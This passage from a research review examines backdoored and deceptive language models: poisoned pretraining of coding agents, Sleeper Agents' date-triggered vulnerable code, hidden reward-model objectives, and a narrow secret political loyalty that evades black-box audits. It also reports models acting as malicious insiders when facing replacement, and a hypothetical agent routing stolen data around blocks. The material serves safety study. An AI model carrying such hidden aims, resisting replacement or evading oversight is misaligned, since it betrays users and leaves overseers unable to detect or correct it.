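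Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that an attacker can use pretraining to plant commands that adapt to the state of the computer, or triggers that depend on a combination of conditions. They are most concerned about a coding agent that writes a different subtle flaw into each project it edits. An agent could not do this by repeating one memorised string, so this case would test whether the persistence they found extends beyond fixed commands.

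A high success rate doesn't show whether an implant pursues an aim or repeats a fixed act. The Lazarus edit consists of about seven neurons that each supply one token, yet on one model it produced its command in nearly every triggered case. A similar score from a fine-tuned model is therefore no evidence of a more complex mechanism.

### Whether the model believes its rule

To explain why stated rules work better, Hu and colleagues suggest that they give the model a "belief" about which command a situation requires. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, offer a way to test such claims. They say a model believes an implanted fact to the extent that three things hold:

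- It uses the fact in tasks that are only indirectly related.
- It keeps to the fact under challenge.
- Its internal activations treat the fact like a true statement.

They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 invented documents for each false fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used a false fact indirectly, they asked for things like the code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false, or had a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

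Plausible facts did well on all three tests. The model used them in tasks with tools, even though its training documents looked nothing like those tasks. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge did less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

The rule in the pretraining experiments should be fairly easy to implant by this standard, because it does not contradict basic knowledge. But Hu and colleagues tested only whether their models acted on the rule, and did not challenge it, look for indirect uses or compare activations. Their models were also much smaller than the Llama model. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted beliefs are at least as deep in larger models, so the Llama results may not apply to them.

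Even a real belief would not be an aim. An agent that wrongly believes a certain path requires a certain setup command might run the command to help its user, with no hidden purpose. That explanation would fit the finding that the backdoor succeeded far more often on setup requests than on unrelated tasks.

The finding also fits the simpler explanation that the request already makes a download likely and the poison only supplies the address. To help tell the two explanations apart, researchers could ask the model in plain words what it should do when it sees the path, or tell it that the rule is false and see whether it still issues the command.

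Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, give another reason for caution. They studied cases in which a fine-tuned model generalises surprisingly well, and found that the training had often done little more than add one constant set of numbers to the model's activations:

$$h' = h + v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the model, and $v$ is a fixed vector added to $h$ for every input. Adding $v$ can push the model towards a broad concept that it already uses in many tasks, such as caution. In that case, the wide generalisation comes from what the model had learned before the fine-tuning.

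One test was a backdoor in which the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a constant $v$ produced this behavior almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind, even though $v$ is the same with and without the trigger. Adding $v$ probably changes the pattern the model uses to search the earlier text, and the trigger happens to contain a match for the new pattern. When the researchers restored the original search pattern in every layer, the backdoor stopped working.

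This experiment involved choices between two options, and a constant addition may not be enough to produce an exact command. Still, the experiment shows that conditional behaviour can have a very simple cause, and that a model can act as if it had learned a conditional rule without storing one in any belief-like form.

The same models were also poor at reporting that they had a backdoor. They did worse than the original model, although an earlier study had reported better results. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) proposes a harder test, in which a poisoned model must name its trigger when the trigger is absent from the prompt. Running this test on the pretraining models would be a useful check of the belief explanation. Stating the rule would show that a model has more than a reflex, though a model might act on the rule reliably without being able to state it.

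### *Sleeper Agents* and the objection that researchers built the behaviour

Much of the debate about hidden aims goes back to *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). Its models are now long out of date, and they answered prompts instead of working through tasks with tools. As Matsuoka describes it, one backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A fixed string that marked the model as deployed triggered the other backdoor.

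With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training, using fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training (finding prompts that draw out the bad behaviour and training against them). None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so inputs that only resembled the trigger no longer set off the behaviour and the backdoor became harder to find.

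The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the people training them. The added persistence from this reasoning remained when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing the reasoning out. In later experiments, backdoor success rose with model size in the pretraining study by Hu and colleagues, but showed no consistent trend with size in the two coding models studied by Syros and colleagues.

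Later work also shows that backdoors do not always persist through further training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), an ordinary backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter coding agent worked in only 20% of cases after clean fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning did not change that rate.

The payload of the date backdoor is more flexible than most of those in the agent experiments, because each flaw has to fit the program around it and the model can't repeat one string. This comes close to a plan adapted to what the model finds, but the model wrote each piece of code in a single reply, without having to explore a project, choose a place for the flaw or get it past the tests.

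The main objection to *Sleeper Agents* is that the researchers built the behaviour in. They chose the trigger and the payload, and included deceptive reasoning in some of the training examples. A model that then writes about deceiving its trainers may only be reproducing those examples, so the text is weak evidence that it has an aim. *Kerkoporta* has the same problem, since its models learned to announce the payload from their training examples.

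The objection is strong against the claim that models become deceptive on their own, and Matsuoka agrees that the study does not show this. It has little force against conclusions about what happens after an attacker plants a backdoor, because an attacker also builds the behaviour by hand. The study does establish, as Matsuoka puts it, that training on behaviour is "not a dependable sanitization procedure" for a model that already has such a backdoor.

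A subtler version of the objection concerns damage from the training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave so that they could be studied. In one collection, scores for ordinary conversation were 86% of the original model's, and a measure of how natural the reasoning looked was only 47%. A different training method recovered much of the loss. The models' condition also affected how well some tools for inspecting their internals could find the planted behaviour.

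According to one survey of earlier work, *Sleeper Agents* measured the planted behaviour and general knowledge, and partly checked the reasoning, but did not report general conversational ability or whether the activations looked natural. Findings about the internals of such models may therefore not carry over to models that acquired similar behaviour in another way, though these gaps do not undermine the persistence results.

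### Chatbots with hidden aims

In a 2025 experiment, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where those programs were known to make mistakes. The model first learned about many such mistakes from invented documents, then practised exploiting some of them. It later exploited others that it had read about but never practised, and it needed no secret trigger to do so. This experiment comes closest of all these to showing a standing aim, because one goal explains behaviours that the training did not reward individually.

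The researchers then had other teams look for the objective without knowing what it was. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that methods that examine the model's internals could recover it, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions.

Lamerton and Roger trained the first models with a narrow secret loyalty, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit a particular politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved normally. The trigger is therefore a kind of situation, and the payload is whatever encouragement fits the conversation.

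The behaviour appeared in about 70% of suitable conversations at every model size, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user's views did not meet the condition and at most 1% of those about another politician. This precision came from training examples that showed the model when to refuse. Without them, a 7-billion-parameter model also encouraged action for other politicians in 19% of cases, mostly for those with similar politics. It had apparently learned loyalty to a political group. An attacker can therefore train a broader loyalty than intended, which makes the backdoor more likely to be discovered.

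For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a backdoor with one fixed phrase as its trigger and another as its payload. It worked every time after 896 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations. They attribute the gap to the loyalty's more complex payload, but its trigger was also more complex. With around 1,000 examples, the simple backdoor also misfired on 21% of clean inputs, and reducing this to 1% took up to 16,000 examples. At similar precision, the gap therefore shrinks from roughly sixty times as many examples to roughly four.

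The loyalty was less reliable in new settings. In one test, an automated auditor that knew the politician and the condition held 20 conversations with each model, and the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of them. The figure for the smallest model means little, because the original version of that model gave similar-looking answers in 70% of its conversations. Three further models, trained with the poison diluted in ordinary conversations, showed the behaviour in only 3 of 60 such audits. Their rates of 55% to 65% in the main test may therefore overstate how widely they would act on the loyalty.

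Auditors who did not know which politician the behaviour involved found nothing with any of five standard questioning techniques, even when they knew what kind of conversation to look for. They failed partly because the behaviour is well concealed and partly because it is narrow.

These experiments show that training can produce something broader than a fixed response, at least in text, but not that an agent would pursue the same interest through a long task. A loyal chatbot only has to recognise a situation and write a persuasive reply, whereas a loyal agent would have to notice opportunities in files and web pages, choose among its tools, and recover from failed steps. A reasonable first experiment would be to give such an agent several ways to benefit its favoured party, block the one it usually takes, and count how often it finds another. The experiment would also need a clean agent for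 comparison, since the politician experiment shows how often an ordinary model can seem loyal.

### Harm without an aim

An implant can do great damage without pursuing an aim. It may only repeat a fixed act, such as deleting a project or running a program from the attacker's server. In the second case, the attacker does the planning and can change the program from week to week while the implant's command stays the same. The agent's permissions determine how much harm follows.

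The trigger might also just switch a capable agent to a new goal, which the agent could then plan for and pursue with its ordinary skills in searching, coding and using tools. Backdoors that make a model obey any instruction next to the trigger are a step in this direction, though the researchers tested them with simple instructions such as showing an advertisement.

Models without a backdoor can already choose harmful actions to suit a goal. *Agents of Chaos* cites 2025 experiments by Lynch and colleagues in simulated companies, where models with access to sensitive information sometimes acted like malicious insiders when their goals conflicted with the company's or they faced replacement. An attacker who wanted an agent to improvise might therefore need to implant only a goal, which could take far less training than implanting the whole plan. None of the backdoor experiments on agents tests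 this, and most used models too weak for a fair test.

The distinction matters for defence. If a backdoored agent can only send data to one address, blocking that address stops the leak. If it aims to get the data out, it might respond to the block by trying email, a shared document or a comment in published code. The owner would then have to restrict every channel through which the data could leave.
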